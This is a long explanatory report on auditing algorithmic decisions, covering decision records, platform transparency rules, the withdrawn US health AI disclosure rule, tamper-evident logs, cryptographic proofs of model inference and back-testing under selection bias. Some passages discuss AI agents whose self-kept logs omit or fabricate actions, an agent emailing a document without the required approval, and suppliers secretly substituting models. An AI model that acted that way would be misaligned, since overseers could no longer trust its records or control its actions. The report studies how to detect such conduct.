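Our first version of the loan record covered six of these. It lacked the reason the case was open to doubt, the limits of the result, the facts the result depended on and the parts that nobody outside the supplier could repeat. The limits may be the most useful addition. If a landlord later learns that the applicant was refused a loan, a note saying the refusal does not establish that she would fail to repay could stop the landlord from reading too much into it.

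Brandes thinks an event needs a record like this only if someone could reasonably dispute the outcome. Otherwise, an ordinary log is enough. One of Brandes's examples, which uses a fixed rule to flag changes to clinical trials, counts as disputable because people could disagree about the choice of rule. A refusal below a fixed cutoff copied from another loan is disputable for the same reason, even though the software only compares two numbers.

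Brandes acknowledges that the removal test is an argument, not a proof. Nobody has tested whether people who have such a record understand or challenge decisions better than people who have an ordinary one.

### Why a valid record can still be useless

Software can check that a record has the right fields. To see how much such a check would catch, Brandes used a template for decision records that Brandes had written earlier. Brandes took three invented records and made 164 defective copies, each with a single defect:

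- 51 copies lacked a required section.
- 60 had an empty field where an answer to one of the ten questions should have been.
- 23 lacked a field that the particular type of decision required.
- 30 contained a contradiction, such as a rule that cited evidence the record did not list.

The template's basic check rejected all 51 copies with a missing section and none of the other 113. Three further checks caught the rest.

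These numbers depend on the template, defects and additional checks that Brandes designed, so they are not a detection rate for real records. With a different mix of defects, the basic check could have caught nearly all of them or hardly any. The basic check also accepted every record after Brandes emptied it as far as the template allowed, which left all 19 fields that answer the ten questions blank. A supplier that advertises "valid" decision records may therefore be promising very little.

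A stock phrase can pass even the stricter checks in place of a real answer. The template came with five example records for different kinds of decision, and all five passed every check despite giving the same route of challenge, word for word. A separate problem is that a general check cannot establish whether a record is true.

A good record can still document a bad decision. In another of Brandes's invented cases, a system flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule that covered only changes made after enrolment began. The record showed that enrolment began after the change, so the rule did not apply. The record passed all four checks, but a reader who compared the dates with the rule would see the mistake and know where to report it. If our lender's software wrongly refuses someone with a score of 631, its record should make the error just as easy to find.

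### How online platforms fill in the form

Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or restricts an account must give the user a statement of reasons. Platforms also submit these statements, without personal data, to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them by mid-November 2026. By Brandes's count, the format's 35 fields contain full answers to four of the ten questions, partial answers to two and no answers to the other four.

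One of the four gaps is less serious than it looks. The public format has no field for how to challenge the decision, but the law requires the platform to tell the affected user. The user can therefore have information that a researcher relying on the database cannot see.

Brandes also examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the format has a field for that. Under a stricter reading, the number rises to 24. Only two statements addressed any of the four questions for which the format has no field. One platform entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. Another admitted copying a date from elsewhere in the form so it could upload the statement.

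The sample is tiny, and 23 of the statements come from one day. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes then checked the grades. The sample can't show how common empty answers are across billions of statements, but it shows that making a field compulsory doesn't guarantee a useful answer. A lender under pressure to process thousands of refusals a week would have the same incentive to paste in a stock reason.

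### Two legal duties to keep records

The law could require records of what a system does or descriptions of the model inside it. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act takes the first approach and will require developers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, to build them so that they can log events automatically. For the refusal in our example, a log could show that version 4.2 returned a score of 604 on 12 March. The lender could not learn from the log alone what kinds of borrowers the supplier had used to build the formula. If the log belongs to the supplier's system, it may also leave out the cutoff.

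A US rule for health software took the second approach. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required developers to disclose "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied with certified software. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the developer, the funding source, the release and revision dates, the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to provide this information in plain language, on the screen or through a link. People in the industry called the disclosures "model cards".

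Such a card could have helped a hospital that was considering the first Epic sepsis model, because a description of the model's inputs might have revealed that it used antibiotic orders. But the card describes the tool as the developer supplies it and contains nothing about individual patients. To investigate a missed case of sepsis, a hospital would also need the patient's scores and the alert threshold in use that day.

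An auditor of our lender would want both kinds of record, because a log helps to reconstruct a single decision and a model card helps a buyer judge the predictor before using it. Neither duty directly covers recording who chose the cutoff and why.

### The US withdraws its disclosure rule

In December 2025 the agency proposed to abolish the source attributes as part of a wider deregulation called HTI-5. It also proposed to stop requiring developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Among other reasons, the proposal cites President Trump's order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI (Federal Register, 2025).

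Developers had reported that most clinical staff lacked the time or technical background to use the information. The agency said it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also knew of no public evidence that the disclosures had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients. It had once estimated that the policy would save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis models, but it now believed these benefits were not appearing. It added that the burden discouraged innovation and that the rule was unfair to developers of certified software, because competitors outside the programme did not have to disclose anything.

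California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected in a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026). Bonta's office had been asking hospitals about their algorithms since 2022. Many hospitals said they had little insight into how a tool worked and relied on the supplier's assurance that it was unbiased. Bonta argued that if staff found the cards hard to use, the agency should improve them. Hospitals also have a legal duty to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, and Bonta warned that they would struggle to do this without information from developers. He answered the complaint that the rule was unfair to certified developers by saying that it still influenced the whole market, because nearly all hospitals use certified software.

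The American Hospital Association, whose members would have been the main users of the cards, also asked the agency to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

The agency made the removal final on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. The objections had some effect on the rest of the package. The agency dropped 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports. But it removed the source attributes and the risk-management requirement in full. Hospitals that want the same information will have to negotiate for it in their contracts, which favours large hospital groups over small rural hospitals. The agency said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes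 Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

### Does anyone read these disclosures?

Neither side had good evidence. The agency said it knew of no public evidence of use, but hospitals have no particular reason to publish which help pages their staff open, and the requirement had been in force for less than a year when the agency proposed to end it. The report that clinicians lacked time for the information came from developers, who stood to save money.

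The evidence on the other side is mostly about what people want. California cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The respondents were members of the coalition, which promotes model cards, and people often say they value information they never read. The coalition introduced its own cards in 36 health systems, which suggests real interest but doesn't show whether the cards changed any decision. Developers could presumably have counted how often users opened the source attributes, but neither the agency nor California cited such a count.

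Design probably matters as well. Brandes cites a user study by Cobbe, Singh and colleagues on disclosures about personal data, which found that how a disclosure is organised affects whether it achieves its purpose. Low readership might therefore mean that people don't need the information, or that developers presented it badly.

The number of doctors and nurses who read a model card is also a poor measure of its value. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert needs to look at the patient, and reading about training data would delay that. The few people who need the card are those who choose the tool, set its threshold or investigate when it fails. One inspectorate uncovered the errors in OxRec by reading the code, and one careful reader at a hospital could similarly protect thousands of patients.

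The agency's stronger point is that it found no hospital that had dropped or tested an algorithm because of the disclosures. If that remained true after several years, the cards would be hard to defend, even if many people said they wanted them. A fair test would have been to ask hospitals' purchasing committees whether a card had ever changed what they bought or how they set it up.

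## When can a provenance record be believed?

A decision record can have every field filled in and still mislead an auditor. Somebody may have changed entries afterwards, left events out, or written down things that never happened. A record has integrity if nobody altered its entries, and it is complete if every event has an entry. A record with both properties can still contain false entries. Suppose the Dutch probation service had kept a signed log of every OxRec score and which formula its software used. The log could have been unaltered and complete, yet its entries about the formula would have been false for seven years because the software had swapped two formulas.

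### What hash chains and signatures can detect

A lender can protect its log with hashes. A hash is a short value that software computes from data, and it changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody edits the score in entry 400, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 401, and a checking program detects the edit. The lender can also add a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, to show that the entries came from the lender.

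Neither method stops the lender from rewriting its own log. It could edit entry 400, recompute every later hash and sign the result with its own key, and the new log would verify. The usual remedy is for the lender to regularly send its latest hash, called a checkpoint, to another party, such as a regulator. If the lender later changes an entry that the checkpoint covers, the hashes will not match. A lender that sends a hash every night has at most a day to alter an entry unnoticed. The regulator never has to see the applicants' data.

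These safeguards protect an entry only once it exists. If the lender never logs a refusal, the chain shows no gap, because the next entry includes the hash of the last refusal the lender did log. A false entry also gets a valid hash and signature. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026; not the Zhao who surveyed algorithms that use predictions) cites an experiment on a log of an AI agent's actions kept by the agent's own software. The experimenters introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

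### Fixing the claim before opening the log

An auditor therefore needs to know which outside records to ask for, and that depends on exactly what the lender claims. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. Zhao adapts these conditions from the standards accountants use, which require an auditor to check whether suitable criteria and enough evidence exist before accepting a job.

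Suppose that a year after the refusal in our example, the lender has moved to version 7 of the score. It claims that every refusal in March used version 7. An auditor could make the claim checkable like this:

| What to fix | Entry for the lender's claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | The March lending policy, under which every refusal must use score version 7 |
| Actions and period | Every consumer loan application that the lender refused from 1 to 31 March |
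| Records and writers | Decision log (the lender), refusal letters (an outside mailing firm), score requests (the supplier) |
| Decision rule | Supported if the records account for every refusal and each used version 7; contradicted if an authentic record shows a refusal that used another version; otherwise undecidable |

If the lender could settle these points after seeing the records, it might define a refusal as anything that appears in its log, and the claim could hardly fail.

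### A thousand letters and 988 log entries

The mailing firm's system shows 1,000 refusal letters for March. The lender's signed log passes verification and has matching entries for 988 of them, all showing version 7. The other 12 letters have no entry.

It is impossible to tell whether the claim is true. The lender may have used version 6 for those 12 applicants and deleted the evidence, or a software fault may have lost the entries. Some of the letters might concern refusals made in February, since the lender has 30 days to notify an applicant. The missing entries therefore don't show that the claim is false. Zhao describes a similar case in which a firm loses a server log while moving its data. No surviving record contains an approval that should have been in that log, but somebody may well have given it.

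One authentic entry showing that a March refusal used version 6 would contradict the claim, no matter how many other entries were missing. A signature on that entry is especially useful, because the lender can't easily disown what it signed. Confirming the claim is much harder, because the auditor has to rule out every possible exception.

The auditor should next ask the supplier for any log of which version it ran for each score request, and look up the 12 applicants there. One March refusal based on version 6 would contradict the claim. If all 12 used version 7, the auditor still has to compare the supplier's log with the other 988 entries, because the lender wrote those itself and could have changed 6 to 7. The auditor must also check for refusals that never led to a letter. Every application decided in March should appear as either a loan or a refusal, so a list of applications kept by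 someone other than the lender would reveal any that appear as neither.

The lender could also get a verdict by making a weaker claim. If the supplier confirms the 988 entries, then at least 98.8% of the refusals behind these letters used version 7, even if the other 12 used version 6. The records would then support a claim of "at least 98%", provided that every refusal led to a letter. But a regulator should not assume that the 12 missing entries resemble the rest, because a lender that deleted entries on purpose would have deleted the ones that looked bad.

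### Why the lender's own log is not enough

Zhao adds three conditions for checking claims about AI agents, which often write the only record of what they do. These conditions apply equally well to a lender's software.

The first is coverage. To support a claim about every action, the auditor needs evidence that would reveal any action that broke the policy. A log written only by the audited party cannot provide it. Suppose that in March the lender refused 988 people, all with version 7. Suppose instead that it also refused one more person with version 6 and left that refusal out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads nothing else must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

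The second condition concerns approval, and Zhao illustrates it with a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent emailed a document to a press address after its chat window recorded a user's confirmation. But the firm's policy required an approval, issued by a separate server, that named the recipient and the attachment. The server's complete log held no such approval, so the email contradicted the firm's claim. The same test applies to a lender that says a loan officer approves every refusal. A tick in its lending software shows only that someone using the officer's account clicked a box. The auditor would need an independent record linking the officer to the specific applicant, score and decision to support the claim. Even that record would not show whether the officer had thought about the case.

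The third condition is that completeness is tested separately from integrity. The lender's hashes and signatures are also identical in the two Marches, as are any checkpoints of its log that a regulator holds, so stronger cryptography on the lender's own entries would not help tell the two Marches apart.

These proofs assume that the outside party records accurately and that the lender can't influence it. A mailing firm probably meets that standard for counting letters. A supplier is less reliable about its own versions, particularly if it told customers it had withdrawn version 6 when it hadn't. Zhao's email case is an invented teaching example, and nobody has yet tested whether auditors who use the method reach better verdicts on real records.

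### How people respond to record-keeping

Records also depend on the people who keep them. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. Software automatically recorded information in 87% of their organisations, but 47% also kept some records by hand. Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the change positive. In answer to another question, 22 said employees had changed their behaviour, in many cases by becoming more careful or taking documentation more seriously.

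Twenty-three respondents said employees had pushed back against record-keeping or tried to evade it. Chappidi and colleagues warn that people may adjust the timing or contents of records, describe events favourably, leave things out or falsify entries, but they did not count how often this happens. One respondent reported that people had made mass changes to information so that it met their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

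One such account cannot show how common falsification is. Most respondents had no more than five years' experience, they were describing their colleagues, and people who falsify records are unlikely to mention it in a survey. Poor record-keeping may be a bigger problem, since 16% of respondents said their organisation had found faults in its records, such as missing details or inconsistencies. An auditor who finds 12 letters without log entries should therefore consider carelessness as well as fraud.

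A hash chain with outside checkpoints would catch the mass changes, because the altered entries would not match a hash the regulator already held. It would not catch an employee who entered a flattering figure in the first place. Our lender should therefore have software record facts such as the score and its version, so that no employee has to type them. Loan officers will still have to write their own reasons, and an officer who expects to be judged on them has an incentive to make them sound thoughtful.

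### Proving which model produced an output

Automatic recording doesn't remove any incentive the supplier has to misreport. If the supplier's log shows version 7, the auditor has only the supplier's word that version 7 ran. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) raises this objection to signed receipts from companies that sell access to language models, because the company signing the receipt is the one whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Such a company might save money by running a smaller model than it advertises, and the customer could not tell from the answer.

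A supplier can provide stronger evidence with a cryptographic proof. It first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). If it later swaps the weights, they will no longer match the fingerprint. For each output, it then proves that a model with that fingerprint produced the output from the stated input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

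*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how such proofs work. The supplier's software rewrites the model's computation as a large set of equations, then proves that it has intermediate values that satisfy all of them. Many of the equations involve very long sums, because a language model mostly multiplies and adds. A method called sumcheck lets a customer check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

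In each round, the prover sends a polynomial that is supposed to give the remaining sum with one variable left open. The customer's software checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the total claimed for that round. It then picks a random number, and the polynomial's value at that number becomes the total to prove in the next round. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the software picks from q numbers, a false polynomial escapes detection in a round with probability at most d/q. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a q of about 2¹²⁴, which makes that chance negligible. After the last round, the software needs only one value of the original function, which it can check against the commitments.

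### What the proofs cost

Producing a proof takes far more computing than producing the output. *zkComposer* (2026), from the chip maker AMD, reports that a system called zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 1,560 times as long as the 0.095 seconds the same machine took to generate the response.

Newer systems have reduced this overhead and can handle much larger models. The largest is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Anthropic and its collaborators tested FlashProve, a prototype released in November 2026, on this model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que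 permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

| System | Model size | Proving speed | Computing needed, compared with running the model | Size of proof and time to check it | Hides the weights? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Not given | Under 200 kB | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times | 135 MiB, 19 seconds | No | Solberg |
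| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second | About 72 to 94 times | 19 MB, 17 seconds | Yes | Help Net Security |

The systems ran on different hardware and did not all prove the same thing. Solberg points out that FlashProve checks only one token of the reply by default. It can also check every token, but against a looser standard.

For a lender, the absolute cost may matter more than the ratio. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. If a language model read each applicant's bank statements in one such request, proving 1,000 refusals would cost $64. The lender could wait for the proof before sending each letter, so speed would hardly matter. Waiting is harder for a customer who needs the answer immediately. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) notes that FlashProve's proof comes after the reply,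 so a tampered answer could arrive before anyone detects the tampering.

The practical obstacles are input length, secrecy and availability. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, too few for several months of bank statements. Sable can handle 16,384, but its proofs do not hide the model and would reveal a supplier's secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits models whose weights are already public. *Beyond Training* (2026), published two months before FlashProve, reports that none of the four vendors it examined sold proofs of this kind. Anthropic does not maintain its release, a research prototype, and has not announced any plan to use it in its commercial services, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*.

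A supplier can get much faster checks by accepting weaker guarantees or revealing more. In the method from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the supplier commits to a record of the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along a path through the network. In the same paper's measurements, a full zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion parameters took 388 seconds. But the lighter proof has to include the model weights along that path, which a supplier that wants to keep its weights secret may not accept.

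A conventional credit score is a much simpler calculation than a language model's output, so proving it should take far less computation. The lender may not even need a proof. If an auditor bound to secrecy had a copy of version 7, the auditor could recompute all 1,000 scores and compare them with the log. Cryptographic proofs are most useful when the supplier won't let anyone see the model, or when the people who need convincing wouldn't trust the auditor.

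### What a valid proof leaves open

A supplier can usually generate proofs only for a slightly different model from the one it normally runs. Language models calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the results can vary with the hardware and the number of requests running at once. FlashProve and Sable avoid this variation by generating proofs for a version that uses whole numbers. Ticong reports that all 192 replies tested from ordinary software differed in at least one position from the top choice of the whole-number version of Llama 4 Maverick, so an honest supplier could fail a check that requires an exact match.

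The supplier could solve this by serving the whole-number version to customers, with some loss of quality. Solberg's version of a 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Solberg's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Song instead checks random samples of the ordinary calculation, allowing for rounding. The default settings are meant to catch a supplier that fakes at least half the work. Such a supplier would have at most a 1/2 chance of passing one random check and a 1/2¹⁰⁵ chance of passing 105 independent checks. But a supplier that faked just under half could pass every time without breaking the rules of the proof. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of checks in each group from 105 to 691, because each check is less likely to hit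 a faked part. Song's prototype took 450 seconds to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, even with fewer checks and a weaker guarantee.

The software that makes and checks the proofs can also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But according to Help Net Security, the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

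Even a flawless proof covers only the output it comes with. If the lender had proofs for its 988 logged refusals, it would know no more about the other 12 than before. A proof also doesn't show that the input was accurate. A supplier could correctly prove that version 7 gives 604 on a credit report that contains a mistake.

A proof also depends on whose fingerprint it uses. If the Dutch probation service had used a fingerprint of its own copy of OxRec, every proof would have verified even though the formulas were swapped. If Oxford had published a fingerprint of the correct formula, the service's software could not have produced a valid proof, and somebody might have found the error in 2018. An auditor who examines a credit-scoring model at the supplier could similarly publish a fingerprint of the version examined. Each lender could then confirm that its scores come from that version, which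 would make it safer to audit the model once on behalf of many lenders.

But a model can be bad even when a proof shows that it ran correctly. The health-needs score that used cost in place of illness ran as its manufacturer intended, so a proof for each patient would have verified. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a supplier prove how well a secret model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. Xia and colleagues report that proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on a 512-token test took 131 seconds. The auditor still has to choose a test that would expose the fault. The health-needs score would have done well on a test that compared predicted with actual healthcare costs.

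## How can a predictor be tested when its supplier is not trusted?

A supplier can prove that it ran the model it promised, but a lender also needs to know whether the model's predictions come true. The simplest way to find out is back-testing, which means comparing past predictions with what happened. The lender should use the scores it recorded at the time, because a supplier that recalculates old scores may use a newer model or already know who defaulted.

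### How many outcomes does a back-test need?

Suppose a predictor is wrong in a share p of cases. To estimate p to within a margin m about 95% of the time, an auditor needs to check about n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m² randomly chosen labelled cases, meaning cases with known outcomes. This number is largest when p is 50%. In that case, a margin of two percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.25/0.0004, or about 2,400 cases. A margin of one point requires four times as many, about 9,600.

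Rarer errors take fewer cases to measure to the same margin, but they usually need a narrower margin. If a supplier claims that 5% of people who score 620 will default, testing about 460 borrowers would estimate the rate to within two percentage points, which is not enough to distinguish 5% from 6%. A margin of one point takes about 1,800 borrowers.

These numbers don't depend on how complicated the model is, so a small lender can test a very large one. But each group needs its own sample, so a lender that wants equally precise error rates for men and women needs enough of both. Our server firm may have only 100 finished projects, which leaves a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either way.

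### The applicants who never got a loan

The formula assumes a random sample of the people the claim covers, and a lender's borrowers are not a random sample of its applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply, the lender approves 6,000 and 300 of them default. The default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the 4,000 refused applicants would have defaulted, to 43%, if all of them would have. The lender cannot tell from its records where in that range the rate falls, and another ten years of records collected in the same way would not settle it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants misstated both the accuracy and the fairness of lending algorithms for applicants as a whole.

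The share of missing outcomes can be much larger than in this example. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examined 390,644 applications made to the online lender LendingClub in 2012. Repayment outcomes existed for only 53,367 of them (14%). Nearly half of the applicants had recorded credit scores below 660, and LendingClub lent to none of them.

Mansouri compared three models by their average error on the worst 5% of their predictions. A model trained to give extra weight to defaults did best on the loans LendingClub had made but worst on the estimated outcomes of all applicants. The second ranking may also be wrong, because those estimates extend the pattern among borrowers to people LendingClub never accepted. But a lender that chose its model by testing only on borrowers would have had no warning that the ranking might change.

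An auditor can report a range for the share of refused people who would have defaulted. Mansouri's method assumes a limit on how far the odds of default can differ between approved and refused people with the same recorded characteristics. If half of the approved people defaulted and the odds differ by at most a factor of two, then between one-third and two-thirds of the refused people would have defaulted.

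To test the method, Mansouri took loans with known outcomes, hid about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways, and compared the three models each time. When Mansouri assumed that the hidden outcomes resembled the visible ones, the method picked a better model in all 120 comparisons and was wrong in 16. When Mansouri allowed the odds to differ by a factor of three, the limit used in hiding the outcomes, the method ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left 23 undecided. A real auditor would have to guess that factor. Our lender also refuses everyone who scores below 620, so there are no approved people with the same scores to compare them with.

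Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with "reject inference", which means predicting how refused applicants would have repaid. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. The bank had refused the people it thought most likely to default, so a model predicting how they would have repaid must learn from people unlike them. The paper also cites evidence that when lenders repeatedly retrain a model this way, its accuracy can rise while its recall, the share of relevant cases it finds, collapses. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi and Lessmann, 2024) develops one correction for training and another for evaluation, and finds the evaluation correction much more promising. In its results, using that correction to decide how many applicants to accept improved profit by about 8%.

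The lender could instead approve a random sample of people it would normally refuse. Suppose it lends $8,000 at 25% interest to 400 people who scored between 580 and 619, and anyone who defaults repays nothing. If 10% default, the other 360 repay $3.6 million on $3.2 million of loans. The lender makes $400,000 and learns that its cutoff is too high. If 30% default, it loses $400,000. Defaults also hurt the borrowers, so the lender would be wise to start with small loans just below the cutoff.

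The lender's choice of which outcomes to look for also matters. In one of Mansouri's tests, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen for how much they could change the result, removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty, while revealing the same number at random removed 16%. Those loans already existed, but a refused applicant has no outcome to reveal until somebody lends to them.

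### What each kind of access allows

Back-testing covers only the cases a deployer has already seen. An auditor needs access to the supplier's system to try other cases or find out why a score fails. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, which lets the auditor submit inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, which also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and intermediate calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, data, documentation and the supplier's own test results.

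| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How changing one input changes the score; whether the software reproduces worked examples; the error rate on cases with known outcomes | Why the model makes its errors; whether customers get the same answers |
| Training data and documentation | What the model predicts, whose records the supplier used and how it tested the model | Whether the documents describe the model in use |
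| The model itself | The score for any input, without the supplier seeing the test; how the model combines its inputs | Whether customers get this version; whether the training labels were sound |

Queries could have exposed the swapped formulas in the Dutch reoffending score OxRec. One line of documentation could reveal that the American health-needs score predicted costs, which queries would have been slow to uncover. An auditor who can choose only one kind of extra access should therefore base the choice on which fault seems most likely.

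A regulator may have the most authority to investigate a predictor but start with the least evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a company that deploys a bought model as a "grey-box" investigator, because it has logs and settings but not the weights or training data. The paper's typical black-box investigator is a regulator called in after an incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced AI models rarely, if ever, receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation. If a lender uses such a model to read bank statements, its auditor might therefore have to rely on querying the model.

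Access can vary with the risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a model with much greater abilities calls for more access and information. A lender could apply the same idea to a credit score by asking for new documentation when the supplier changes what the score predicts, and running only test queries when the supplier just refits the weights.

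### Is the model as good as it could be?

A back-test might show that a model is 80% accurate, but not whether a similar model could do better. In an MIT lecture, *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) gives the example of a seller who asks $1,000,000 for such a model. If a similar model could reach 95%, the buyer should refuse. The buyer could find out by training one, but would then have to pay for the data and computing power that buying the model was meant to save.

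In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) asked whether a buyer could check a model with far less data than it takes to train one. The buyer has a few labelled examples and can question the seller, who has more resources and may lie. They called this approach PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how programs learn from examples.

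Let L(h) be the share of cases in the buyer's population that model h gets wrong, and L(H) the lowest share that any model in an agreed class H could achieve. The buyer wants a nearly optimal model, meaning one with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. A class is PAC verifiable if some procedure for the buyer and an honest seller meets two conditions for every population, every ε and every chance of failure δ:

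- **Completeness:** if the seller follows the procedure, the buyer ends up with a nearly optimal model with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness:** whatever the seller does, the buyer either rejects or ends up with a nearly optimal model with probability at least 1 − δ.

The buyer can estimate L(h) with an ordinary back-test. L(H) is harder because it depends on every model in the class, including those nobody has built. The seller can help by supplying evidence that no model in the class could do much better.

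Suppose, for example, that the class contains every credit rule of the form "predict repayment for anyone who scores at least t". The seller says that 8% of the population score below 600 but repay, and another 8% score above 640 but default. A cutoff low enough to be right about anyone in the first group is wrong about everyone in the second, and any other cutoff is wrong about everyone in the first. Every cutoff therefore has an error rate of at least 8%. If the seller's own cutoff is wrong 9% of the time, it is within one percentage point of the best possible. The buyer can confirm the 8% minimum by checking the sizes of the two groups, without trying every cutoff.

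Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to rules made of d separate cutoffs. The number of examples needed to learn a good rule grows in proportion to d, while the number needed to check one grows roughly as √d. The standard for this result is slightly weaker, since the accepted rule's error rate can be up to twice the lowest possible, plus ε. For a different class of rules, they devised a procedure in which the buyer sends the seller many questions, including some whose answers the buyer already knows, so a seller that lies risks being caught.

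Checking does not always take fewer examples than learning. The same researchers constructed a class for which it takes about as many. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) proved that a fixed number of labelled examples would be enough for any class if the honest seller had unlimited computing power, which no real seller has. The buyer's examples must also come from the whole population, so our lender would still need to know how some refused applicants would have repaid.

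### Checking the seller's description of the population

In 2026 researchers connected PAC verification with distribution testing, an older problem in which someone uses samples to decide whether an unknown population matches a given description. A full match is usually too expensive to test when each person has many characteristics. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, ask only whether the population and the description look alike to a limited set of yes-or-no rules F. They measure the difference by the rule that separates the two most:

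dist(P, Q) = the largest value of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| over all rules f in F

In the verification procedure, the seller sends a model and a complete description of the population. The buyer uses its own examples to test whether any model in the class would have a noticeably different error rate on the description than on the real population. If none would, the buyer can work out the best possible error rate from the description alone. Otherwise, the buyer rejects what the seller sent.

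A good distribution test therefore lets a buyer check models. A way to check models also gives a distribution test, but only for some populations. Bun and colleagues used this link between the two problems to improve the known bound for rules made of k intervals, such as "scores from 580 to 600 or from 640 to 700". The number of examples the checker needs now grows as √k/ε² instead of √k/ε^2.5. With ε at one percentage point, that is a tenfold reduction if the constants in the two formulas are equal.

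These procedures would be tedious for a supplier with hundreds of customers, because each customer would have to question it separately. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, replace this questioning with a certificate that the supplier publishes once. The certificate lists the answers to the statistical queries used in training, and each customer checks those answers on a small sample of its own. If the number of queries rises from 100 to 10,000, the data needed for training grows about tenfold, but the data needed for checking only doubles.

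If a customer accepts the certificate, then with high probability the model is valid for the customer's population, even if the supplier trained it on a different one. But when the populations differ, the customer may reject an honest supplier's certificate and then have to find another supplier or pay for its own model. Checking the certificate also reduces only the data the customer needs and not the computing time, because the customer has to retrace the training steps. A small lender may find the computation harder than collecting the sample.

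### When a supplier may answer the auditor differently

A lender that back-tests its recorded scores has an advantage over an outside auditor, because the supplier sent those scores before anyone had chosen which to check. A regulator that sends new queries to the supplier can't be sure that customers would get the same answers. For example, Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had monitored the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements and removed the advertisements those searches would find.

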